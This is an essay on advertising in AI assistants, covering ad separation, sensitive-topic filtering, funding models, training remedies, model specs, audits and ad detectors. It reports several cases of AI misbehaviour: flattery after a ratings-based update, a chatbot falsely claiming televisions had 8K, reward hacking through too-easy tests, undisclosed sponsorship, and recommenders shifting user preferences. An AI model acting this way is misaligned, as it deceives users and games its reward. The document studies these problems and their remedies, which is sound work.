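The best-known breach of the wall between journalism and advertising came in 1999, when the Los Angeles Times devoted an issue of its magazine to the Staples Center, a new sports arena, and secretly agreed to share the profits with the arena. Most of the journalists who worked on the issue didn't know about the deal. Mark Willes, who ran the paper's parent company, had already paired editors with business managers and talked of taking a bazooka to the wall. More than 300 of the paper's journalists signed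 a protest, and the paper then published a long investigation of itself.

The separation between editorial and advertising weakened further as publishers' ad revenue fell. American newspapers' ad revenue dropped from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2020, according to Pew Research Center estimates. In 2013, the magazine publisher Time Inc. made its editors report to business executives. A year later, the New York Times made the labels on its sponsored articles smaller and less explicit, according to the trade magazine Ad Age.

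OpenAI's ad revenue is growing, but a missed target can create some of the same pressure. An assistant also lacks two things that helped protect newspapers. Every reader of a paper got the same articles, so outsiders could count the recommendations, whereas an assistant writes a different answer for each user. And the journalists in Los Angeles could recognise a breach and object to it publicly. At an AI company, the staff who train and test the model would have to do this. They can do it only if they know what the ad team has asked for, so the company should keep a written record of such requests. The record would cost almost nothing to keep, although it might embarrass the company if it were used in court.

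### Ways around a partial separation

Product tests are probably the easiest way for ad revenue to influence an assistant that is never shown ads. Suppose a company compares two equally helpful versions of its assistant every month, and one earns 1% more from ads, perhaps because it mentions products slightly more often. If the company always releases the higher earner, its ad revenue per user rises by nearly 13% in a year, although nobody trained the assistant to sell. Krueger and colleagues found that the same kind of selection brought back long-term incentives in their experiments.

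The company could prevent this by comparing versions only among free users who see no ads, so that neither version can earn more ad revenue than the other. At December's ad revenue rate of $3 billion a year, showing no ads to 5% of ChatGPT's ad audience would cost OpenAI about $150 million a year. The company would also have to promise not to reverse a release because ad revenue fell afterwards. It might find that promise harder to keep than paying for the ad-free group, judging by how Google's ads team reacted to the change in Chrome.

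An assistant can also create places for ads through what it writes. ChatGPT's ad system reads the conversation, and much of that text comes from the assistant. If someone says they are always tired and the assistant mentions mattresses, a mattress ad looks relevant. Ads can appear even when the user shows no intention to buy anything. AdExchanger gives the example of someone who asks how to format a résumé and sees an ad for a graphic design platform. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduces a visual format that can appear while ChatGPT generates an image, so ad space is already expanding beyond the end of an answer.

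Choosing ads based only on what the user wrote would stop the assistant's own remarks from triggering them. But the ads would match the conversation less well, and the assistant could still get around the rule by asking whether the user needs new shoes and waiting for a yes. A fixed limit on ads per conversation would remove the reward for prolonging it. Each extra ad earns the company 2.5 cents at $25 per thousand views, but after the limit the company would earn nothing more, even though long conversations cost the most to run.

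Memory is useful for both answers and ads, so it is hard to tell why a company built a particular memory feature. An assistant that remembers a runner's bad knee can give better advice. An assistant that also records favourite brands, spending limits and upcoming purchases may be collecting them for advertisers. The model that writes the answers is then given the same notes. Qiu and Mei point out that a commercial association stored in memory can affect every later conversation, at no extra cost and with no natural end.

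The remedy is to store the assistant's memory and the user's ad history separately. The ad system couldn't read the memory, and the assistant couldn't read which ads the user had seen or clicked. Even a list of ads is revealing. Qiu and Mei cite work by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which language models inferred people's politics, employment status and education from the ads they had been shown. With separate storage, OpenAI would have to give up ads like Awan's hiking-shoe discount, and some users would miss them.

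Sponsored agents remove the separation between ad and answer, because the advertiser's agent gives the answers. Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026) describes someone who clicks an ad for a dining table and asks the agent whether it will fit in the room. The agent's chat is labeled and separate from the original conversation. In Digiday's *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT ad format*, the furniture seller Wayfair says it is testing an agent with guardrails for product accuracy, transparency and handing customers over to its service staff, none of which would require the agent to mention that a rival's table is cheaper.

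According to Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*, a business can now enter the same kind of chat for free by publishing an agent that users reach through ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations, and OpenAI's Benji Shomair says the free and paid versions should use the same agent. So a user can start with independent advice and end up talking to a seller without clicking an ad. OpenAI builds the agents from each business's instructions and product list and doesn't let companies bring their own, so it can set rules for all of them.

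Three rules would help most. An advertiser's agent should start with no knowledge of the earlier chat, it should look clearly different from ChatGPT, and a button should let the user ask ChatGPT for an independent comparison at any point. The first rule would stop an agent from using, for example, a fear of injury that a runner had confided to ChatGPT, but it would also force people to repeat themselves. Advertisers would probably pay less for an agent with the comparison button, because it would make it easy for customers to compare rivals.

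### When ads appear, and to whom

An ad that is fully separate from the answer can still exploit someone when they are vulnerable. The usual proposals are to show no ads in conversations about health or distress, none to minors, and none based on what the assistant remembers about a person. OpenAI has versions of the first two, and it lets users turn off personalisation.

At ChatGPT's scale, software has to decide which conversations count. OpenAI's Ritendra Datta told AdExchanger that ChatGPT gets "millions of requests per minute", so the company turns its written policies into machine-learning models. Any such model will miss some sensitive conversations and block ads in some harmless ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of conversations involve someone in distress, and that the model catches 95% of these but also blocks ads in 2% of the others. In a million conversations, 500 involving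 someone in distress would still be eligible for ads, and ads would be blocked in 19,800 harmless ones.

A stricter setting might halve the number of distressed people shown an ad, to 250, but block ads in 5% of harmless conversations, or 49,500. If each blocked conversation would have carried one ad at $25 per thousand views, the stricter setting would cost about $750, or $3 for each distressed person spared an ad. That seems cheap, which suggests that a company should block ads whenever it is unsure.

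Deciding which topics count as sensitive is harder. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* notes that people tell ChatGPT about their marriages and money worries. Someone who can't pay the rent may ask for help with a budget, which a classifier is likely to label as ordinary personal finance. A conversation can also become sensitive after an ad has appeared, as when a question about sleep turns into one about grief. A company could deal with some of these cases by treating debt and bereavement as sensitive too, and by showing no ads for a few days after any sensitive conversation, but it would lose a lot of finance advertising.

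The safest rule for protecting minors is to show no ads unless the company is confident that the user is an adult. Many adults would also see no ads, which would cost the company money but do those users no obvious harm. The rule also avoids asking everyone for an identity document.

A rule against using past chats is much easier to apply, because it doesn't require the software to interpret anything. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version of ChatGPT's ads that uses only the current topic, the user's rough location and their device, and gives users a choice before any personalisation begins. OpenAI's Samantha Jacobson told an advertising conference that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less" than what they are trying to do. If she is right, OpenAI could make this version permanent everywhere and lose little.

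Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* reports, however, that since 30 October 2026 OpenAI has by default let its system rewrite an ad's headline and description to suit the conversation or the user's interests. Advertisers can opt out, but those who don't can't preview every version and don't have to approve each one. The system could therefore turn an ad for a cushioned shoe into an ad about knee injuries when the user has just mentioned a knee injury. This would be less likely if the system could only choose between texts that a reviewer had already seen, but small advertisers would then have to write more versions themselves.

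### Anthropic's case for no ads

In February 2026, Anthropic promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations with Claude, that advertisers would not influence its answers, and that those answers would include no product placements users hadn't asked for. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives several reasons. People reveal more in an open-ended conversation than in a search, and an "appreciable portion" of Claude's conversations are about sensitive or deeply personal matters. Developers also don't fully understand how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour, so an incentive to advertise could have unintended effects.

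Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and conditions in the bedroom, depending on what might help. An assistant with ads would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell the user something. Anthropic grants that helping and selling often coincide, but argues that users shouldn't have to wonder which aim is behind an answer.

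Anthropic's argument against separated ads is different and more relevant to ChatGPT. It thinks that even ads that don't affect the answer reward the company for longer and more frequent use, when the most useful conversation may be short. It accepts that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems. But it expects ad incentives to expand once they become part of revenue targets, which is roughly what happened at Google.

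The engagement argument is weaker when advertisers pay per click, and Anthropic's subscriptions also give it a reason to want users to return. The argument about expansion has better evidence, but it is a prediction about what companies tend to do and doesn't show that OpenAI must do it.

Anthropic leaves room to change its promise, but says it would explain why: "Should we need to revisit this approach, we'll be transparent about our reasons." In the same statement, Anthropic also anticipates Claude handling purchases and bookings from start to finish when users initiate them. It doesn't say whether it could take a commission on these transactions, which would bring back a conflict of interest even without ads.

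Anthropic also still has to screen what Claude reads, because refusing ads doesn't stop outside sellers from trying to influence its answers through web content. Qiu and Mei cite one study in which adding quotations, statistics and citations to a web page made it up to about 40% more visible in language models' answers. In another, manipulated web content made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera.

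Anthropic mocked ads in chatbots in its Super Bowl commercials, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on 4 February. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*, he called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest" because they showed a kind of ad that OpenAI had promised never to run. He also accused Anthropic of selling "an expensive product to rich people" and wrote that "More Texans use ChatGPT for free than total people use Claude in the US."

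Altman had a point about the commercials, in which a trainer and a therapist interrupt their advice to sell something, because ChatGPT doesn't do that. But his reply doesn't address Anthropic's claim that ads change what a company wants from its users even when they are kept separate from the answers. His "rich people" remark is unfair, since Claude also has a free version. Free access is still the stronger part of his case, because a company that refuses ads does nothing for people it can't afford to serve.

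### Who would lose access

AdExchanger reports that Shomair went further than Altman, saying OpenAI's mission requires an ad business because far more people need to use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it. The table compares the main ways to fund an assistant.

| Funding | Who pays | Who gets less |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions only | Users | Anyone who can't or won't pay |
| Subscriptions and business contracts, with a free plan | Subscribers and companies | Free users, if the company tightens their limits |
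| Ads, with a paid plan to remove them | Advertisers and subscribers | Nobody loses access, but people who can't pay keep the ads |
| Ads, with fewer messages for free users who refuse them | Advertisers, subscribers and companies | Heavy users who refuse ads |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | People outside the country or the scheme |

Funding AI assistants through subscriptions alone would exclude many users. In October 2025, ChatGPT had a reported 35 million Plus or Pro subscribers among 800 million weekly users, or about 4%, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. More people would pay if there were no free plan, but many others would have to stop using ChatGPT or switch to a rival.

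Few companies propose that, and the more realistic alternative is a free plan supported by paying customers. Anthropic funds Claude this way. It also offers discounts to nonprofits and says it may introduce cheaper subscriptions and regional prices. Ads currently bring OpenAI about $3 a year for each free or Go user, assuming there are roughly a billion. To replace that money, each of those 35 million subscribers would have to pay about $86 more a year, or $7 a month. That is a lot to ask, but ads are still a small share of OpenAI's revenue, so other income must already be paying for much of the free service. If OpenAI reached its goal of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, giving up ads would cost it far more.

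Letting users pay to remove ads keeps the assistant available to everyone but divides users by income. The people who still see ads include those whom an overpriced pair of shoes or a bad loan would hurt most. OpenAI also lets users refuse ads if they accept fewer messages, which is fairer in this respect because it costs no money. This option is least useful to people who rely on the free plan all day, such as a student without a tutor.

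Public funding could remove both the ads and the price. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that Altman and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had discussed giving ChatGPT Plus to everyone in the country for up to £2 billion, or about £29 a person, although Kyle apparently never took the idea very seriously. Switzerland has instead put public money into a model called Apertus, which two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Anyone can download Apertus, but somebody still has to pay to run it for the public.

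A government that pays for an assistant also has an interest in its answers, particularly those about the government. Broadcasters such as the BBC have dealt with a similar problem through a separate licence fee and a board that ministers do not directly control, though ministers still apply pressure when they set the fee. Government influence is a much smaller worry than a sponsor's influence when someone is choosing running shoes, but it could be a larger one when they are deciding how to vote.

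## Changing what assistants are optimised for, and checking them for bias

If training rewards an assistant for influencing people, keeping payments from affecting its answers isn't enough to prevent manipulation. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had no ads, an update trained partly on users' ratings caused it to flatter them. Researchers have therefore tried to change what training rewards. Much of the early work concerns recommender systems, because their choices are easier to simulate than free text.

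### Penalising changes in what users want

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each person's preferences, simulates their next choice under the new recommender, adds that choice to the record and repeats.

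The predicted changes then need a standard to judge them against. The researchers don't try to define a good change. They pick two paths that they consider fairly safe: preferences stay as they were at the start, or they develop as they would if the recommender chose items at random. The random version stands in for having no recommender, and the researchers call its effects "natural" shifts. The new reward is

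$$\text{actual engagement} + \nu_1 \times \text{engagement under starting preferences} + \nu_2 \times \text{engagement under natural preferences}$$

where the engineers choose the weights *ν*₁ and *ν*₂. In the earlier example, a recommender could earn 15 clicks by alarming a reader about injuries, or 12 by showing only articles about running. Suppose the reader would originally have clicked on 20% of the articles about protective gear, and that their preferences wouldn't have changed naturally. Judged by those preferences, the alarming plan is worth only 5 clicks and the honest plan still 12. With both weights at 1, the honest plan wins by 36 to 25.

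The researchers tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and so more profitable, if the recommender moved their preferences in a certain direction. The table compares two recommenders trained for long-term reward.

| Recommender | Actual engagement | Engagement under starting preferences | Engagement under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
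| Reward with the two added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The loss of engagement is 30%, though the paper calls it slight. It was 14% when the researchers trained the recommenders on a learned model of the users, as a real company would have to. The learned model also overestimated the ordinary recommender's combined score, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

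Neither standard is much of a guide to what is good for people. A beginner who comes to love running because of good articles has moved away from both, and the new reward would penalise the recommender for this. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. They also chose a simulation in which manipulation was rewarded, so the test shows that the method can reduce manipulation, but not how much manipulation real recommenders would produce without it.

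### Taking away the reward for influence

A large enough gain in engagement could still outweigh the added terms. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the gain itself. They draw a diagram of how the system's actions affect its reward and mark as "delicate" any part of the world, such as a person's preferences, whose proper state is hard to specify and which is easy to harm on purpose. During training, they calculate the reward as if the delicate parts had followed a default course, whatever the system did. The alarming plan would then earn 5 clicks instead of 15, so the system would gain nothing by frightening the reader.

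Their simplest test is a small game. A program earns 1 point for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 by a short one, but a person blocks the short path. With an ordinary reward, the program's best strategy is to push the person into a river, but with the path-specific reward, its best strategy is to take the long path. If a random move knocks the person into the river, the program then takes the short path, so it can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause.

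Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. Users' interests still drifted, but more slowly than with the ordinary reward, and accuracy did not fall meaningfully. In this simulation, people became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests. The method therefore protects users only where accidental influence does little harm. An assistant can have this kind of influence if it often names a brand just because the brand is well known, which makes the brand even better known.

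The paper acknowledges that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice. In the news test, the researchers protected users' preferences but let the recommender build their loyalty, because they assumed that good service earns it. However, companion apps can also keep users by making them feel guilty for leaving.

The method is harder to apply to shopping advice. Honest and slanted recommendations both work by changing what the runner believes about a shoe. If the assistant is rewarded for sales, removing any reward that comes through the runner's beliefs also removes the reward for giving useful information. It would be simpler not to reward the assistant for sales at all.

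### Rewarding single replies

Developers can also reward each reply on its own, which gives an assistant less reason to change what people want. But this removes the reward for useful preparation, such as asking a runner about their knee before recommending a shoe.

*MONA* (2025) tries to restore that benefit. The system learns from the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's estimate, made without waiting to see what happens, of how much the step will help later. A question about the knee earns approval because its purpose is clear, but a step towards an obscure plan earns nothing extra. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for software and then the software itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy to pass, and MONA largely prevented this.

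The method gives up some protection against tricks that work in a single step, such as misleading headlines, because these are considered easier to deal with. But in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a recommender that always chooses clickbait if it considers only the next click, but avoids it when looking further ahead because disappointed users stop trusting the recommender. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Shortening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of manipulation and encourage another. An overseer with a sales target might also approve of the wrong steps.

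### Waiting for a considered judgement

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, delay the rating. In their shopping simulation, a simulated customer needs a particular feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three products have it. The customer decides what to buy, a separate language model simulates the outcome, and the customer then rates the service. Because the chatbot's sales talk doesn't affect the simulated outcome, the chatbot gains less by raising false hopes.

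The researchers also scored each purchase directly. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A runner who paid $160 for shoes when a $100 pair would have done scores 0.63. Yun and colleagues' neuron auctions had no such term.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers grew more satisfied while their purchases got worse. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who received a requirement and chose from a few prepared questions.

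| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from choices to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The ratings just after the chat hardly differ, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better adviser.

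This is the most promising of the training remedies for shopping, but buyers in the study learned only whether their product had the required feature, not whether a cheaper one would have been enough. A chatbot rewarded on that basis could still leave out the runner's two cheaper pairs. Another version gives the evaluator all the relevant information, which would expose the omission, but somebody has to collect that information. The method also suits needs that can be checked, such as whether a television has 8K, better than matters of taste, such as whether a novel suits its reader.

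### Which version of the user counts

Waiting for a later judgement doesn't help if the assistant has changed the person who makes it. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later she asks it to ignore that and order a burger. If the assistant has since soothed her health worries, she may be entirely satisfied, although she would have been horrified when she made the first request.

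The researchers compared eight ways to decide whose judgement the system should serve. All eight have serious flaws.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system makes users easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Any influence counts as a success if the user ends up approving |
| The user's at the start | The system holds users to views they might have outgrown |
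| The user's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help users improve on that |
| The user's at each moment, with influence on preferences forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The user's at the current step only | The system can still learn clickbait |
| One version of the user that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still change the user |
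| Every possible version of the user, all of whom must prefer the system to inaction | The system may be able to do almost nothing |

In the flight test, by contrast, the choice is usually easy. If two flights are equally good, a traveller has no reason to want the one that costs $750 more, whatever else they come to believe. A company can forbid its assistant from hiding the cheaper flight without deciding what people ought to want. The problem is much harder for a companion chatbot, or for an assistant that slowly gives someone a taste for expensive brands.

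None of these tests used an ad-funded assistant. A company would also have to adopt a reward that might reduce user engagement, and outsiders couldn't easily confirm that it had done so.

### What the developers' own rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Published rules give people something concrete to examine and question, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues.

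OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the February 2025 edition put OpenAI's rules first, followed by the instructions of the developer (the operator, or company that builds a product on the model), the user's instructions, default guidelines and untrusted text. A booking website's instructions therefore outrank its customers', but the website can't override OpenAI's rules. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that developers may set the model's style or role, but may not present it as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. The model also may not steer people by stressing or omitting important perspectives. The article's examples are climate policy and taxation, but leaving out two cheaper pairs of shoes looks like the same fault.

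Editions since late 2025 also forbid the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. On engagement, they tell it not to encourage emotional dependence or isolate users from other people.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, though it concedes that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate. It distinguishes between Anthropic, operators and users. Under the constitution, Claude should follow an operator's unusual instruction if the operator plausibly has a legitimate business reason. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude shouldn't manipulate users against those interests, for example through false urgency.

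The constitution is more explicit about engagement. It says that Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to make them use or rely on it more, and that people should return only because it does them good. It also says that Anthropic's commercial interests should get no special weight in Claude's advice. However, *Value Leakage* found that every Anthropic model tested was biased towards the company when giving career advice.

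Neither document clearly settles the case of the sponsored flight. A website has an ordinary business reason to promote its partners, and whether overpaying by $750 damages a customer's basic interests depends on how much money they have. A specific rule, such as always disclosing a paid recommendation, would be easier to test.

Written rules also don't ensure that models follow them. GPT-5.1 came out months after OpenAI's rule against hidden agendas, yet it usually failed to disclose the sponsorship in the flight test. Claude 4.5 Opus usually failed to disclose it too, but that model came out two months before Anthropic published the constitution.

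### Comparing answers with and without the influence

A counterfactual audit tests behaviour directly. The auditor asks the same questions of two versions of an assistant that differ only in the commercial influence. Qiu and Mei define the effect as

$$\text{influence} = P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\emptyset), u, c)$$

Here *x* is the product, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the conversation, *π* the commercial influence and ∅ its absence. "Do" means that the auditor switches the influence on or off. Comparing sponsored and unsponsored products could mislead, since popular brands may both advertise more and deserve more recommendations. If an assistant recommends a shoe in 30% of answers with the influence and 20% without it, the effect is 10 percentage points.

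An assistant's answers vary by chance, so the auditor needs enough of them to distinguish an effect from luck. The usual approximation for the number of answers from each version is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two recommendation rates. The figure 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance).

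| Recommendation rate without and with the influence | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | About 290 |
| 20% and 22% | About 6,500 |
| 20% and 21% | About 25,600 |

Halving the size of the effect roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. Software can submit thousands of questions at low cost, so even the test in the last row is feasible for a regulator or a well-funded university.

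A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If an assistant steers only 2% of users but raises their rate from 20% to 70%, the overall rate rises to just 21%. The chatbot studied by Williams and colleagues learned to single out a group of this size. An auditor should therefore use test accounts that resemble people in debt, lonely people and others whom a company could exploit. Within the right group, a few dozen answers would be enough to detect the steering.

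Testing many product categories creates false alarms. An auditor who checks 50 unbiased categories at 5% significance should expect two or three to look biased by chance. Lowering the significance level to 0.1% for each category prevents most of these false alarms, but raises the first figure in the table from 290 answers to about 630. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking one question 290 times tests only that question, and a slightly different wording could produce another result.

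The auditor also has to check for missing alternatives, which Qiu and Mei point out that most measures of answer quality don't detect, although they do detect distorted facts. The auditor could list the suitable products before the test and count how often each version mentions them. In the runner's case, the auditor could also record the price of the first shoe recommended and whether the answer attaches warnings only to rival shoes, as the assistants in the book experiment tended to do with rival products.

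### Getting the version without ads

Researchers can run this comparison on a booking assistant they have built, because they write both system prompts. They can't do the same with ChatGPT or Copilot. A paid account has no ads, but it may also have a different model, longer memory or higher limits. Answers from before and after the launch of ads may differ because the company updated the model in between. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. They avoided the problem in their own experiment by choosing the sponsored books at random.

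A company could supply the baseline by giving auditors a switch that turns off every commercial input while keeping the model version, memory and settings the same. It would also have to give them the documents the assistant retrieved, with their ranking scores. According to Qiu and Mei, bias can enter when the system selects what to read, and outside auditors usually can't see those scores. The auditors would need to choose the questions themselves and keep them secret so that the company couldn't prepare for the test.

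An advertiser could run a weaker version of this test without the company's help. It could buy ads in randomly chosen weeks and have test accounts ask for advice every week. If ChatGPT recommended its shoes more often in the weeks with ads, that would be strong evidence against answer independence. A researcher could do the same with a small product, as 404 Media did when it bought ads to test OpenAI's targeting. But the test would detect only influence that starts and stops with the campaign.

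A switch has a similar limitation. If training has already taught the model to favour large advertisers, both versions will favour them and the measured effect will be zero. Detecting that would take a second copy of the model, trained without the commercial data. Even then, an audit could show that payment changed the advice, but not that the advice was fair to begin with. Qiu and Mei warn that a neutral baseline is hard to define, because models emphasise some things and omit others without any payment.

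### Detectors and blockers

Users can't run thousands of comparisons, so some researchers have built software that looks for ads woven into a single answer. In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024), Sebastian Schmidt and colleagues had a language model insert ads into answers from search assistants, then trained small text classifiers to find them. The best classifiers found more than 90% of the ads, and more than 90% of the answers they flagged contained ads. General-purpose language models struggled with the same task.

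Reported results were even better in 2025, when the research competition Touché asked teams to write woven-in ads and to detect them. One team, JU-NLP, reported detection scores of 0.99 to 1.00, where 1 means no missed ads and no false alarms. But the competition's ads were generated by a known set of methods, and a company could use a method the detector had never seen. It could also train its ad-writing model against the detector until the promotional tone disappeared.

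False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use than in a test with many ads. Suppose 1% of answers contain a woven-in ad, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of clean answers. In 10,000 answers, it would find 90 ads and raise 990 false alarms. Only one warning in 12 would be right, so users would soon ignore the warnings.

The deeper difficulty is that paid and unpaid praise for a famous shoe can be identical. Qiu and Mei point out that the evidence that detectors work comes from inserted ads, not subtler influence. Slanted framing may not mention a brand that a detector could find, and if an answer leaves out cheaper shoes, the text itself contains no evidence of that bias.

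Blockers have the same weakness. Separated ads are the easiest to remove, at least in a web browser. Buchodi found that ChatGPT's ads arrive separately from the answer, so a blocker can remove them without rewriting it. Removing a woven-in ad requires another language model to rewrite the answer. That model could delete the praise for the $160 shoe, but it couldn't restore the cheaper pairs without repeating the search. It might also delete a good recommendation that nobody had paid for.

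Widespread ad blocking could make matters worse. If people block ads that are separate from the answer but can't block ads woven into it, a company loses money on the separate ads and gains a reason to switch to ads that change the answer.

### Assistants that work only for the buyer

A user can instead choose an assistant from an organisation that accepts no advertising. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, offers its members an assistant called AskCR. It draws on the organisation's own tests, so the runner gets advice based on evidence that a seller didn't write. Consumer Reports does earn commissions when people buy through some of the links on its website, so it can still have a conflict of interest.

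However, most shopping assistants have to rely on shops' pages and outside tools, which can mislead even an assistant designed to serve the buyer. In *CAVEAT*, sponsored slots led GPT-5.6 Sol to make worse purchases, although it had not been told to favour anyone. An assistant that works for the buyer would need to search several shops, ignore the order of their results and compare total prices.

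Such an assistant may be most useful as a second opinion. If it finds a suitable $100 pair that the runner's usual assistant left out, the runner learns of an omission that no detector could have found in the original answer. The comparison fails if both assistants rely on the same web pages and both miss that pair.
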